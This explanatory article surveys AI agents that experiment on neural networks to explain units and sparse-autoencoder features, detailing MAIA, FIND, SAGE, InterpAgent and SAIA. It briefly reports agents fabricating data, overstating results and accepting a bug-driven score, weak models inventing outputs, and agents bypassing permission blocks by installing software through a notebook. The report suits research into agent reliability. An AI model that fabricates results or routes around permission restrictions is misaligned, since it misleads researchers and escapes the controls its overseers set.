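# AI agents that run experiments on neural networks to explain them

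## What these agents are and why they run experiments

An interpretability agent is a pretrained language or vision-language model that studies another neural network, the *target network*, by experimenting on it. The agent forms a hypothesis about some part of the target network, tests it by choosing an input or changing something inside the network, observes the response and revises the hypothesis. Interpretability is the field that studies what trained networks have learned and how they compute their outputs. Researchers built the first such agents in 2023, largely because there was more work than the available people could do. The largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and a person needs several rounds of guessing and checking to study just one carefully.

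### One unit, studied by hand

A network trained to sort photographs by scene, for example, contains many *units* (single neurons, channels or attention heads). Each unit outputs a number, called its *activation*, for a given input. Researchers may want to know what a particular unit responds to.

A person would usually start by running a large collection of photographs through the network and looking at the ones with the highest activations. These are the unit's *exemplars*. Writing $a_i(x)$ for the activation of unit $i$ on input $x$, the exemplar set is

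$$E_i = \{x : a_i(x) > \eta_i\}$$

where $\eta_i$ is a high threshold. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, put the threshold at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations and kept 15 images per unit. One of their examples is a unit in a scene classifier that fires on patches of grass near animals, and stays quiet on grass with no animal nearby.

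It would be hard to get that far from the exemplars alone. Suppose all 15 show livestock in a meadow. "Grass" fits them, and so do "grass near animals" and "farmland". The three descriptions only come apart on other pictures:

| Test image | Predicted by "grass" | Predicted by "grass near animals" | Predicted by "farmland" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep in a meadow (an exemplar) | high | high | high |
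| The same meadow with the sheep erased | high | low | high |
| A dog on a city lawn | high | high | low |

Collecting more exemplars doesn't help much, because selecting for high activation discards the pictures for which the descriptions make different predictions. Photographs with low activations carry some of the missing information, but they differ from the exemplars in many ways. If every meadow in the collection has sheep in it, researchers can't tell from those photographs whether the sheep matter. They can find out by erasing the sheep from an exemplar and leaving the rest unchanged. In an *input intervention* like this, the researcher changes one aspect of an input and measures how the target network's response changes.

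### Units, features and sparse autoencoders

Many units, unlike the grass unit, have no single answer. Hernandez and colleagues also show one that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, which have little in common except, perhaps, how they look at low resolution. Researchers call such units *polysemantic*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a unit as polysemantic if inputs from two distinct concepts both produce large activations and changing those activations affects the network's behaviour on both concepts.

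The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction across many units. If this is right, it is often better to label *features* than units. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, either in one unit or in a direction across many.

To find features, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of many thousands. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, give the common form. For a vector $x$ of activations from one layer,

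$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The equation on the left is the encoder. It subtracts a constant baseline $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the activations and multiplies the result by $W_e$, a matrix whose rows each measure how strongly one feature's pattern is present. The bias $b_e$ raises or lowers the threshold for each feature to activate. ReLU then sets negative values to zero, so each feature is either off or has a positive activation. The vector $f$ of feature activations is much longer than $x$.

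The equation on the right, the decoder, rebuilds the original activations. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction $d_j$ that belongs to feature $j$. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, write the same step as a sum, which makes it easier to read:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j f_j d_j$$

The reconstruction is a constant plus each active feature's direction, scaled by how active the feature is. Training minimises

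$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The squared error keeps the reconstruction close to the original. The other term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the total size of the feature activations. Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but as Barez and colleagues point out, that count has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so training could not use it. Penalising total size also lowers the activations of features that are present. Some newer SAEs avoid this by keeping only the $k$ largest feature activations for each input.

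Training an SAE doesn't label its features. It produces each one as a direction and a column of numbers, and someone has to work out what the feature represents. SAEs also gave researchers far more objects to label. Tan and colleagues use a public SAE for Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google language model, that has 131,072 features at a single layer. SAE features are better objects to label, but Han and colleagues report that many still respond to several distinct patterns, so SAEs only partly solve the original problem.

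### One-shot labelling

Researchers first dealt with the large number of units by having a model write the labels. In *one-shot labelling*, a model describes a unit from a fixed set of examples and runs no further experiments.

Before 2022, automatic methods for vision networks mostly picked labels from a fixed list of concepts. Hernandez and colleagues replaced the list with free text. They showed people the exemplars of about 20,000 units from seven vision models, collected three descriptions of each, and trained a captioning model on the result. Their system, MILAN, labels a new unit by searching for the description $d$ that maximises

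$$\log p(d \mid E_i) - \log p(d)$$

The first term is high when a person would plausibly use $d$ to describe these exemplars. Subtracting $\log p(d)$ lowers the score of descriptions that people use for any unit, such as "objects". In practice, this second term had a weight of only 0.2, because at full weight it produced broken English. On four networks held out of training, MILAN's labels scored between 0.31 and 0.38 for text similarity to human labels, while labels from NetDissect, a fixed-list method, scored between 0.21 and 0.25. MILAN sometimes made mistakes, such as labeling brass instruments as noodle dishes. It also left out the cupcakes when describing the unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes.

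A year later, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to text. An explainer model reads passages together with a neuron's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word) and writes a short explanation of what activates the neuron (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). The explainer was GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. GPT-4 also scored each explanation by using it to predict the neuron's activations and comparing the predictions with the real values. It labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 this way. Just over 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority scored poorly.

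In the same announcement, the researchers noted that even a high-scoring explanation describes a correlation in the passages the explainer read, and may fail on other kinds of text. They got better scores when they had GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and then revise its explanation using the neuron's activations on them. They also said they would eventually like models to form and test hypotheses "just as an interpretability researcher would", and the agents built in the following years try to do this.

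Later work found a one-shot label that was too broad. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with machine-written labels, described one feature of the language model Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". That was a reasonable reading of the examples, but Han and colleagues had their system write new test sentences and found that the feature responds to "can't" and almost nothing else. Its activation was zero on "won't" and "don't".

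*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports a stranger case from Google's Gemma-2 family. The one-shot label for a feature was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After testing and revision, every new hypothesis mentioned informal French. The original label described the topic of the exemplars but not their language.

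### What counts as an agent

These systems have four parts. The *backbone* is the pretrained language or vision-language model that does the reasoning. The *tools* are functions the backbone can call, many of which are themselves pretrained models, such as an image generator that draws a test picture from a written prompt or an editor that removes an object from a photograph. The *target network* is the network being studied. In the *loop* that connects these parts, the backbone reads the result of one experiment before it chooses the next.

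The loop is the most important part of the definition. A labelling pipeline can use a very capable model and still be one-shot if a person decided in advance which examples the model would see. Other automated methods run experiments but contain no agent. For example, some programs search for a *circuit*, a set of components that together perform a particular task, by testing one connection after another under a fixed rule. These programs find the components but don't determine what each one does.

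*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of autonomy, from fixed one-shot workflows to agents that design every experiment themselves. Several recent systems fall in between. SAGE, for example, follows a fixed order of steps: propose explanations, write a test text, read the activation, then accept, reject or revise the explanations. The model decides what the test text contains. SAGE counts as an agent in this report because the content of each new experiment depends on the result of the one before.

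### From 2023 to 2026

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham et al., 2023) introduced the first language-model agent of this kind, along with a benchmark of functions whose true behaviour is known. Earlier systems captioned input–output pairs that someone had already selected, but this agent chose its own inputs, which were limited to text and numbers. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) extended the idea to images with MAIA, a vision-language model with tools for finding, generating and editing pictures. In 2025, SAGE applied the same approach to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in language models.

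Work in 2026 has mostly aimed at larger targets. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent finds relevant features as well as explaining them, so a user can ask for "features related to Spanish" without knowing where to look. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent the components of a known circuit and asked for the role of each. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) does the same. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents what is probably the most ambitious system so far. The system divides the work among agents for hypotheses, experiments, verification and revision, gives them a library of 32 methods, and aims at general mechanisms, such as how a language model separates facts from what a person in the text believes. The older design is still in use. *AnyBottle* (2026) runs a compact version of MAIA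 on small, locally hosted models to label visual concepts, with an instruction to conclude after 25 rounds.

More freedom to experiment has not always produced better explanations. Haklay and colleagues compared their agent with a single pass over the results of experiments chosen beforehand, and found that the two matched published human explanations about equally well on six circuit tasks. They doubt that matching published explanations is a good test, so the result is hard to interpret. Still, it is a reason not to assume that letting an agent choose its experiments as it goes is worth the extra effort.

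### Changing the input and changing the network

The discussion so far has covered what makes a unit or feature respond, but not what the response then does inside the network. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, a neuron that fires on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a count of sentences. An agent could test many sentences and still learn only that the neuron fires on full stops.

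Telling these possibilities apart takes an *internal intervention*: changing a value inside the network during a run and measuring the effect on the output. The experimenter can set the neuron to zero, or replace its value with the one it takes on a different input, a technique called activation patching. With an SAE feature there is also steering, which adds some multiple $\alpha$ of the feature's direction to the network's internal state $h$:

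$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d_j$$

If the output shifts towards the concept, the direction has some influence on it.

The statement "this neuron represents dogs" therefore makes two claims: that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to dogs and on no others, and that it affects how the network handles dogs. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tests these claims separately. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. Tan and colleagues asked ten agents to find the SAE feature that best matched a given concept, and compared their choices with experts' choices. For telling texts about the concept from other texts, the best agent score was 93 out of 100, against 99 for the experts' features. For steering the model's output towards the concept, the best agent score was 31, against 58 for the experts' features.

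Some agents never look inside the target network. They write prompts, read the replies and try to predict what the model will do next, which is often what a user wants to know. Barez and colleagues report that it has been difficult to show that access to the internals improves these predictions, although it should. In one comparison they cite, agents got no clear benefit from activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

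## How the agent plans, runs and stops an experiment

Several later systems, including *AnyBottle*, reuse the design of MAIA, the 2024 vision agent. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, which keeps MAIA's loop and adds a check at the end. In MAIA, *AnyBottle* and SAIA, the backbone writes its experiments as short programs.

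### MAIA's loop, step by step

MAIA's backbone, originally OpenAI's GPT-4V, starts with a manual for the functions it can call and a task prompt that the researcher writes. Giving MAIA a new task mostly means writing a new prompt. To get a label for a unit, for example, the researcher asks which visual concepts activate it most strongly, and adds that there may be one specific concept, several unrelated ones or something very general.

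The functions come in two groups, or "classes" in programming terms. The `System` class gives access to the target network. The researcher sets it up by naming a model, a layer and a unit, such as unit 122 in layer 4 of the image classifier ResNet-152. The agent can then pass it a list of images. For each image, `System` returns the unit's highest activation anywhere in the image and a masked copy that darkens everything except the region responsible. The masked copy helps the agent tell whether the unit responded to, for example, a dog or the lawn around it, which the activation alone doesn't show. When MAIA looked for biases in a classifier, `System` returned the probability of one image class instead of a unit's activation, and the rest of the setup stayed the same.

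The `Tools` class contains everything else:

| Function | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| `dataset_exemplars` | The 15 photographs from a standard collection (ImageNet) that activate the unit most, with masks |
| `text2image` | New images drawn from written prompts |
| `edit_images` | Pairs of images, before and after an edit |
| `describe_images` | Descriptions of the highlighted regions, written by a second copy of GPT-4V that knows nothing about the experiments so far |
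| `summarize_images` | A description of what a group of images has in common, also from a fresh copy |
| `log_experiment` | A record of the results that later steps can use |

MAIA often begins with the exemplars. From then on it combines the functions in Python. For the unit that responds to grass near animals, a program might look like this:

```python
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    scenes = ["sheep in a green meadow"] * 2
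    edits = ["replace the sheep with hay bales",
             "replace the grass with sand"]
    images, titles = tools.edit_images(scenes, edits)
    activations, masked = system.neuron(images)
    tools.log_experiment(activations, masked, titles, "")
```

This produces four images, two of meadows with sheep and an edited version of each. If the unit responds to grass in general, only the second edit should lower its activation. If it responds to grass only when an animal is nearby, both edits should.

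After each run, the agent summarises what the activating images have in common, ideally without reference to its earlier guesses. It then rewrites a numbered list of hypotheses and writes another program to test them. A hypothesis can combine concepts ("dogs OR cars OR birds"), and the designers encourage the agent to include both general and very specific ones. The whole loop is short:

```
history = manual for System and Tools + task prompt
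repeat:
    reply = backbone(history)      # hypotheses, then a program or an answer
    if reply contains a final description:
        return the description and its short label
    results = run the program in reply, using system and tools
    history = history + reply + the results that the program logged
```

The agent chooses which results to log, and only logged results are available in later steps. If it logs only the images that fit its hypothesis, it can't go back to the ones that don't.

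The agent's final answer is a description and one or more short labels, such as "grass surrounding animals". The designers ask for a description that is specific ("dogs running on the grass" rather than "dog") and complete, listing every concept if the unit responds to several. These requirements conflict, and having to meet both causes much of the difficulty in deciding when to stop. Eight interpretability researchers who did the same task with the same functions needed a median of 7 interactions per unit, and as many as 39 for the difficult ones.

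### A complete run: the "road transport" function

The 2023 agent from FIND used a simpler version of this loop, with one command and no images. Schwettmann and colleagues published a complete run in which the agent, using GPT-4, investigates a function that takes a word and returns a number between 0 and 1. The number measures how closely the word is associated with a hidden concept, in this case road transport.

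Behind the function is another language model, Vicuna-13B, with instructions to answer 1 if the word is associated with the concept and 0 if it isn't. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers, the function returns

$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}$$

The agent sees only $s$. It made four queries, with 25 words in total:

| Query | Words with a clear response | Words close to zero |
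|---|---|---|
| 1 | car 0.98 | cat, dog, fish, tree, house |
| 2 | bicycle 0.41 | love, hate, happiness, sadness, airplane |
| 3 | bus 0.98, train 0.13 | boat, walking, running, swimming, lion, television |
| 4 | motorcycle 0.95, scooter 0.54 | helicopter, submarine, spaceship |

The first query makes animals, plants and buildings unlikely, and "car" happens to be a hit. Many possibilities remain, including vehicles, machines and anything to do with roads.

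In the second query, the four words for emotions add little, but the other two are more useful. "Airplane" scores 0.001, so the concept can't be vehicles in general, and the middling score for "bicycle" suggests that an engine isn't essential. The agent then concluded that the function responds to transportation, although the score for "airplane" counted against that.

The third query corrects this. "Boat" rules out travel by water, "walking" and "running" rule out getting around on land without a vehicle, and "television" is evidence against machines. The most informative word is "train", the only one that separates "ground transport" from "road transport", since trains don't use roads. Its score of 0.13 is about a hundred times higher than the scores of the unrelated words but far below the score for "bus", yet the agent still settled on ground transport.

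The fourth query could not have helped the agent choose between the two hypotheses, because both predict the same results for all five words. Motorcycles and scooters travel on the ground and on roads, while helicopters, submarines and spaceships do neither. "Tram" and "locomotive" would have been better choices.

In its final description, the agent called the function selective for ground transportation vehicles. This is too broad, since it includes trains. It may also be too narrow, because the function measures association with a subject, and words such as "motorway" or "traffic light" might score highly too. The agent didn't test this, as every road-related word it tried was a vehicle. It also listed scooters alongside cars and buses without mentioning that scooters scored only about half as high, and it left out bicycles.

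The prompt may partly explain this, because the researchers asked for a good, simple description that covers most of the function's behaviour, and "ground transportation" covers most of these 25 words. The run was also of typical length, as GPT-4 averaged 4.1 interactions per function. The two much weaker Llama-2 models averaged 1.4 and often made up the function's outputs instead of running it.

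In another published run, the agent chose a good experiment but misread the result. The hidden function was a smooth step down from 9.7 to 0.7, centred at $x = 5.7$. After testing a few widely spaced inputs, the agent tested every whole number from −50 to 50. The step was clear in the results, with outputs of 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, but the agent wrote that the function falls between −6 and 0. It needed to compare this description with the data it already had, and more queries would not have fixed the error.

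### One agent or several

MAIA and the FIND agent each give nearly all the work to one model in one long conversation. SAGE, the system for SAE features, divides the work among four roles. An explainer reads the ten strongest exemplars and proposes four explanations, at least one of which should be about what will not activate the feature. A designer writes a test text for each explanation, and the system measures the feature's activation on it. An analyzer interprets the activation and a reviewer decides what happens to the explanation. Han and colleagues allow four decisions:

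| Decision | When it applies | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The text activates the feature strongly, as predicted | The explanation goes into the final answer |
| Reject | Repeated tests fail or keep contradicting the explanation | SAGE drops the explanation |
| Refine | The activation matches the prediction only in part | SAGE rewrites the explanation and tests it again |
| Refute | The activation contradicts the prediction | SAGE keeps the explanation but tries a different text |

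"Refute" is a confusing name, because SAGE keeps the explanation. One surprising result may be due to the test text. For example, suppose SAGE is testing the label "negative contractions" on the feature that responds to "can't". If "won't" gives zero activation, SAGE can try "don't" before narrowing or dropping the explanation.

SAGE makes these decisions separately for each explanation, so it can accept two explanations for the same feature. This helps when a feature responds to several unrelated things. In the road transport run, by contrast, the agent worked with a single hypothesis and had no rival to test it against.

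In InterpAgent, the system by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, a supervisor passes the user's request to one of two sub-agents and does no analysis itself. FeatureFinder looks for features whose activations distinguish one group of texts from others, such as Spanish texts from texts in other languages. FeatureExplainer tests explanations of a feature on 12 texts that should activate it and 12 matched texts that should not. The sub-agents run in no fixed order, so a user can ask for the search alone, or for an explanation of a feature that an earlier search found.

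FeatureExplainer scores each explanation in seven ways and uses the weakest results to guide the next revision. For example, if a language model can't use the explanation to tell activating texts from others, the explanation is probably too broad. The next version also has to differ from earlier attempts in both meaning and structure, which should keep the agent from rewording the same idea.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando argue for using several agents instead of one. A single agent would have to carry all the evidence from the search into the explanation stage, and they argue that explanations get worse as the context grows. They also argue that separate parts are easier to inspect and replace. The argument about context is plausible, but their main experiments compare InterpAgent with one-shot labels, not with a single agent doing the same work. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the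 improvement comes from dividing the work among agents and how much comes from running tests at all.

Dividing the roles doesn't guarantee independent judgement. In SAGE's experiments GPT-5 filled all four roles, so a misconception GPT-5 tends to have could affect the explanation, the test text and the review. The division does provide a separate prompt for each role and a decision about every explanation, which a person can check afterwards.

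InterpAgent also filters features by topic. Before the system forms a hypothesis, a language model judges whether the feature relates to the topics the user is studying, and the system abandons the feature if it doesn't. The system repeats the check on its first hypothesis. This saves effort for someone who only wants features about Spanish, for example. The filter would be a poor choice for someone who wants to find out what is in the network, because it may discard features nobody expected.

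### Fixed tools or a notebook

Designers also have to decide how much the agent can do for itself. Tan and colleagues give their agent a single way to probe the target network. It sends up to 64 texts it has written and receives either the most active SAE features or measurements of the features it asks about. MAIA is more flexible because it can combine its functions in any program it writes. The most flexible option is a code notebook, in which the agent can write and run any code.

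Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes several months of work with agents at an interpretability company. Its main lesson is to give agents direct access to a notebook that keeps its state between steps. An agent that works with ordinary scripts may wait several minutes for a large model to load, hit a trivial error and have to start again. In a notebook, the model stays in memory, so the agent reruns only the part that failed. The notebook also keeps code, results and comments in one file, whereas script-writing agents tended to produce many nearly identical files. Having everything in one file helps the people who check the results, whose time is the main limit on how many experiments Goodfire can run.

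A notebook suits questions that have no obvious procedure, because the designer doesn't have to anticipate which tools the agent will need. Goodfire gave its agent Evo 2 (a model trained on DNA), an SAE and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and told it to find interesting features. The agent found one that responds to genes for ribosomal RNA. Researchers had already reported this feature in the Evo 2 preprint.

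An agent that can write code freely may bypass restrictions. Goodfire saw agents try to install software, get blocked by permissions, and then install it through the notebook, where the block didn't apply. A notebook agent therefore needs its own restrictions or an isolated machine. Even in MAIA's design, the agent can break its own tools, and *AnyBottle* explicitly forbids the model to overwrite or recreate the `system` and `tools` objects. It also asks for small experiments, with one to three prompts or edits per program.

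A well-planned experiment can also fail because of errors in the code. HYVE, the circuit-explaining agent by Khan and colleagues, has a library of helper functions and can also write its own code. Before each test, it must write down which results would support its hypothesis and which would refute it. Of the four models compared as HYVE's backbone, GPT-5.4 produced the soundest test plans, but only 52% of its code executions ran without an error, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

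Parkhamchuk and Payne, who built an agent to explain SAE features in a 2025 research mentoring programme, considered giving it a notebook but chose fixed tools, which they expected to be cheaper and to leave records that were easier to read. The tool they found most useful tests a hypothesis with texts that should activate the feature, texts that should not, pairs of texts that differ only in the element being tested, and texts designed to disprove the hypothesis. The FIND agent could have used the last kind of test in its fourth query.

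Even with fixed tools, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between \$0.39 and \$1.70 per feature using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. InterpAgent cost about \$0.006 per feature with GPT-4o-mini, for 13 model calls and roughly 17,000 tokens. This is 34 times the cost of a one-shot label, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that InterpAgent's cost would rise to about \$0.12 per feature with GPT-5.4. Labeling a whole SAE with 131,072 features would cost about \$800 with the cheapest version of InterpAgent and between \$51,000 and \$223,000 with Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent.

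These two systems are weak evidence for comparing fixed tools with notebooks, because they use different models and their runs differ greatly in length. Long runs of Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent used between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens. Goodfire gives no cost per feature. On the available evidence, fixed tools seem sensible for asking the same question about thousands of features, and a notebook for a one-off question.

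### Confirmation bias and when to stop

MAIA's designers tell it to continue until it has proved or disproved all its hypotheses, and to answer only once it is confident after several experiments. The agent judges its own confidence and sometimes stops too soon. In one run, it generated an underwater image that activated the unit more strongly than any of the exemplars. Without testing further, it based its description on this single image, and the description was far too specific.

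The instructions may have contributed. MAIA is told to update its hypotheses only if the new activations are higher than before. This is reasonable when searching for the strongest input, but it gives the agent little reason to learn from low activations, which often show that a hypothesis is wrong. The log can also include a reminder to keep experimenting while activations are below a threshold set by the exemplars. One image with a very high activation is enough to satisfy both rules.

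MAIA guards against confirmation bias by using a second copy of GPT-4V to describe images without knowing the hypotheses. An agent that expects a bowtie may see one in an ambiguous patch of cloth, but the second copy has no such expectation. This only helps prevent MAIA from misreading images. In the underwater case, a blind description would presumably have been accurate, and the mistake was to generalise from it. MAIA also decides when to use the second copy, and mostly does so when earlier hypotheses have failed or the images are complicated, so it is less likely to use it when it thinks it has already found the answer. The designers concluded that MAIA still needs a person to watch for confirmation bias and for conclusions drawn from too few examples.

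Goodfire describes the same tendency in agents with far more freedom. A software agent can check its work by running tests, but a research agent has no comparable way to confirm that an experiment is finished or its result correct. Goodfire found that its agents leaned towards optimism. When they couldn't obtain a dataset, some invented data that showed the expected trend. They also described weak results as meaningful and accepted a perfect score that came from a bug. Goodfire's partial remedy is a critic, a second agent that reviews the work during or after the experiment. Using a different model as the critic can help. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in an experiment that Claude Sonnet 4 had written.

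Agents can also go on for too long. In several of Parkhamchuk and Payne's runs, the agent reached a correct explanation partway through, kept revising and ended with a worse one. In another, it tested four theories over five rounds, then spent 45 attempts rewording its explanation to gain 2% on an automatic score, without running another experiment. Part of the problem was that early findings got lost in the long record. A larger budget alone would probably not have helped, but the explanations improved when the agent saved its observations as it went and reread them before the final answer.

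Other designers have replaced the agent's confidence with explicit rules:

| System | Stops when | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| MAIA, as used in *AnyBottle* | The agent is confident | 25 rounds |
| SAGE | It has accepted or rejected every explanation, and a final review finds no gaps | A maximum number of turns, then three reviews |
| InterpAgent | The best explanation stays the same, its average rank barely improves, and new controls reveal no more false positives | A fixed budget, such as five revisions |
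| SAIA | The explanation predicts the network's response to new images | 10 rounds |

SAGE's final review partly addresses the problem of small samples. The reviewer checks that each explanation has had at least two or three tests and can order more. InterpAgent's rule goes further in one respect, because it requires the agent to search for counterexamples and find none. A stable explanation is weak evidence by itself, since an explanation also stays the same when the agent stops looking for counterexamples.

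A stopping rule can also reflect which mistake would be worse. In one task, MAIA had to decide whether a unit responds to a single breed of dog in any setting or is "spurious", meaning that it also responds to other breeds or depends on the background. The designers told it to stop as soon as it had several pieces of evidence against the unit, to run more tests if the evidence was mixed, and to answer "spurious" if it was still unsure. This will discard some good units, which is acceptable if the aim is to build a classifier from reliable ones.

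*Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations* (2026) applies fixed rules to a much longer investigation of a network trained on data from individual cells. One agent ran the experiments, and another proposed hypotheses and decided which to pursue. They tested 183 hypotheses over 63 rounds, dropping any line of enquiry after two negative results in a row. Every positive result had to beat at least one comparison with randomly shuffled data, which guards against patterns that would appear by chance in any data of the same shape. With this many hypotheses, some false ones can still be expected to pass unless the threshold accounts for the number of tests. If all 183 were false and each had a 5% chance of passing, about nine would pass.

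SAIA's check addresses the underwater mistake most directly. Once the agent has a description, a separate copy of the language model uses it to write prompts for two sets of new images, one that should score high and one that should score low. If the target network's scores don't separate the two sets clearly enough, the agent sees the results and starts another round. An overly specific description is likely to fail this test, because some of the images that should score low will score high. Most runs need two to four rounds. Li and colleagues found that SAIA's descriptions predicted the network's behaviour better than those of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and backbone. They were also better than the best of ten independent MAIA-style runs, so the improvement doesn't come only from having more attempts.

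The check is weaker when a description is true but incomplete. Li and colleagues built five test models that each require two attributes at once, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in 80% of cases, and the MAIA-style agent in none. In five other models, where either attribute was enough, SAIA found both in only 20% of cases. Li and colleagues suspect that SAIA stops once it has found one. For example, if its description is "wooden benches" and the images that should score low show metal benches in a park, those images do score low and the description passes. The agent then never tries a metal bench on a beach, which would also score high.

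## Choosing, generating and editing test inputs

To test how a network responds to a metal bench on a beach, an agent needs a picture of one. It can search a dataset, generate a new image from a written prompt, or change one thing in an existing image.

### What each source can show

Dataset exemplars are real photographs, so they show what a unit responds to in the kind of image the network was built for. They are a good source of first hypotheses, and starting with them also helped the agent in FIND. But they include only the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the strongest activations of an SAE feature often suggest a tidy pattern, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of its activations, look different and much noisier. So they gave their agent random texts and samples from the whole activation range as well as the top examples.

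An agent that generates images isn't limited to what the dataset contains. MAIA, for example, tested one unit with images of a bowtie on a pet and then on a child. Its manual also suggests changing one part of a prompt at a time. In its example, a fox and a rabbit watch a film under a starry sky, then a bear replaces the rabbit, then sunrise replaces the night. The images still differ in many other ways, because the generator draws a new fox in a new position each time.

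An example in SAIA's manual generates five images from the same prompt and averages their scores. Averaging reduces random variation between images, but not the generator's consistent biases. Li and colleagues noticed that the prompt "a person wearing a tie" almost always produced a man. Averaging the scores of even a hundred such images would not show whether a unit responds to ties or to men.

Edited pairs keep most of the scene fixed. They can also show things that no dataset contains, such as the horse with antelope horns that MAIA used in one experiment. MAIA's original editing tool generated a picture from a prompt and then changed it. The tools in SAIA and *AnyBottle* accept an existing image, so those agents can edit a real exemplar.

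### Taking tools away from MAIA

MAIA's designers tested how much these sources matter by changing which ones the agent could use. They ran the test on about 25 units from each of three vision networks: ResNet-152, DINO (trained on images without labels) and CLIP (trained to match images with captions). One version of MAIA had exemplars but no image generator. Another had the generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, but no exemplars. A third used DALL-E 3, a better generator, instead of Stable Diffusion.

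Each description was scored using images generated from prompts that a language model wrote. Some prompts were for images that should activate the unit according to the description, and others were for neutral images. The table gives the unit's average activation on the first group, then on the neutral images. A good description produces a high first number and a low second one.

| Target network | Exemplars only | Stable Diffusion only | With DALL-E 3 |
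|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 / 1.54 | 3.56 / 1.33 | 4.64 / 1.53 |
| DINO | 1.48 / −0.37 | 1.98 / −0.23 | 1.88 / −0.27 |
| CLIP | 2.34 / 1.90 | 3.62 / 1.75 | 4.34 / 1.90 |

The version with only exemplars did worst on CLIP, where its descriptions barely separated the two sets of images. This may be partly because the test images were generated, which could favour an agent that had worked with generated images. The designers also report that the full system, which uses both exemplars and generated images, did better on average than either restricted version.

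DALL-E 3 helped with ResNet-152 and CLIP but not with DINO, where the first number was slightly lower than with Stable Diffusion alone (1.88 against 1.98). With so few units, this is probably best treated as a tie, though even a tie is a little surprising because the DALL-E 3 version appears to have kept the exemplars and so had two advantages. The designers took the overall result as a sign that MAIA may be limited more by its tools than by its ability to use them, which fits the results for two of the three networks.

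### Measuring the effect of an edit

Suppose an agent edits $n$ images. Write $x_i$ for the original version of image $i$, $x_i'$ for the edited version and $a$ for the unit's activation. The effect of the edit is the mean change over these matched pairs:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a(x_i') - a(x_i)\right]$$

If the edit takes away something the unit responds to, the effect is negative.

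*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines the quantity that such an experiment tries to estimate. For a classifier output $f$ and a concept $C$ that is either present or absent,

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}_g\left[f(I) \mid do(C=1)\right] - \mathbb{E}_g\left[f(I) \mid do(C=0)\right]$$

Here $I$ is an image and $g$ is the process that produces images. The notation $do(C=1)$ means that someone puts the concept into the image, instead of collecting images that already contain it, which tend to differ in other ways too. (The formula subtracts "absent" from "present", so an edit that removes the concept gives the opposite sign.)

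The effect also depends on $g$. A bowtie could matter a lot in studio portraits and very little in street scenes. *CEBaB* (2022), which applies these ideas to text, separates the effect of changing a concept in one input from its effect in general. Each edited pair estimates an individual effect, and the mean estimates the general effect only if the pairs are typical.

A trained network normally gives the same activation every time it receives the same image. If a unit's activation changes after an agent tells an image editor to remove a bowtie, some difference between the two images must have caused the change, but that difference may not be the bowtie. To attribute the change to the bowtie, the agent needs to know that the editor removed it and changed nothing else that affects the unit.

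Suppose an agent suspects that a neuron responds to bowties. A picture of a man in a bowtie in front of a wall gives an activation of 7.1. When the agent replaces the bowtie with a plain shirt, the activation falls to 2.0. When it changes only the wall in the original picture, the activation is 6.8.

The wall edit is a control. Many editors redraw the whole picture, which can shift its colours or blur fine detail, and the neuron might react to that. If this explained the fall to 2.0, changing the wall should have caused a similar fall. Subtracting the control's change from the bowtie edit's change gives

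$$(2.0 - 7.1) - (6.8 - 7.1) = -5.1 + 0.3 = -4.8$$

If the picture is an exemplar, the control also gives an idea of how much the activation drops just because the picture was changed. Exemplars are pictures with unusually high activations, so almost any change is likely to lower the activation somewhat.

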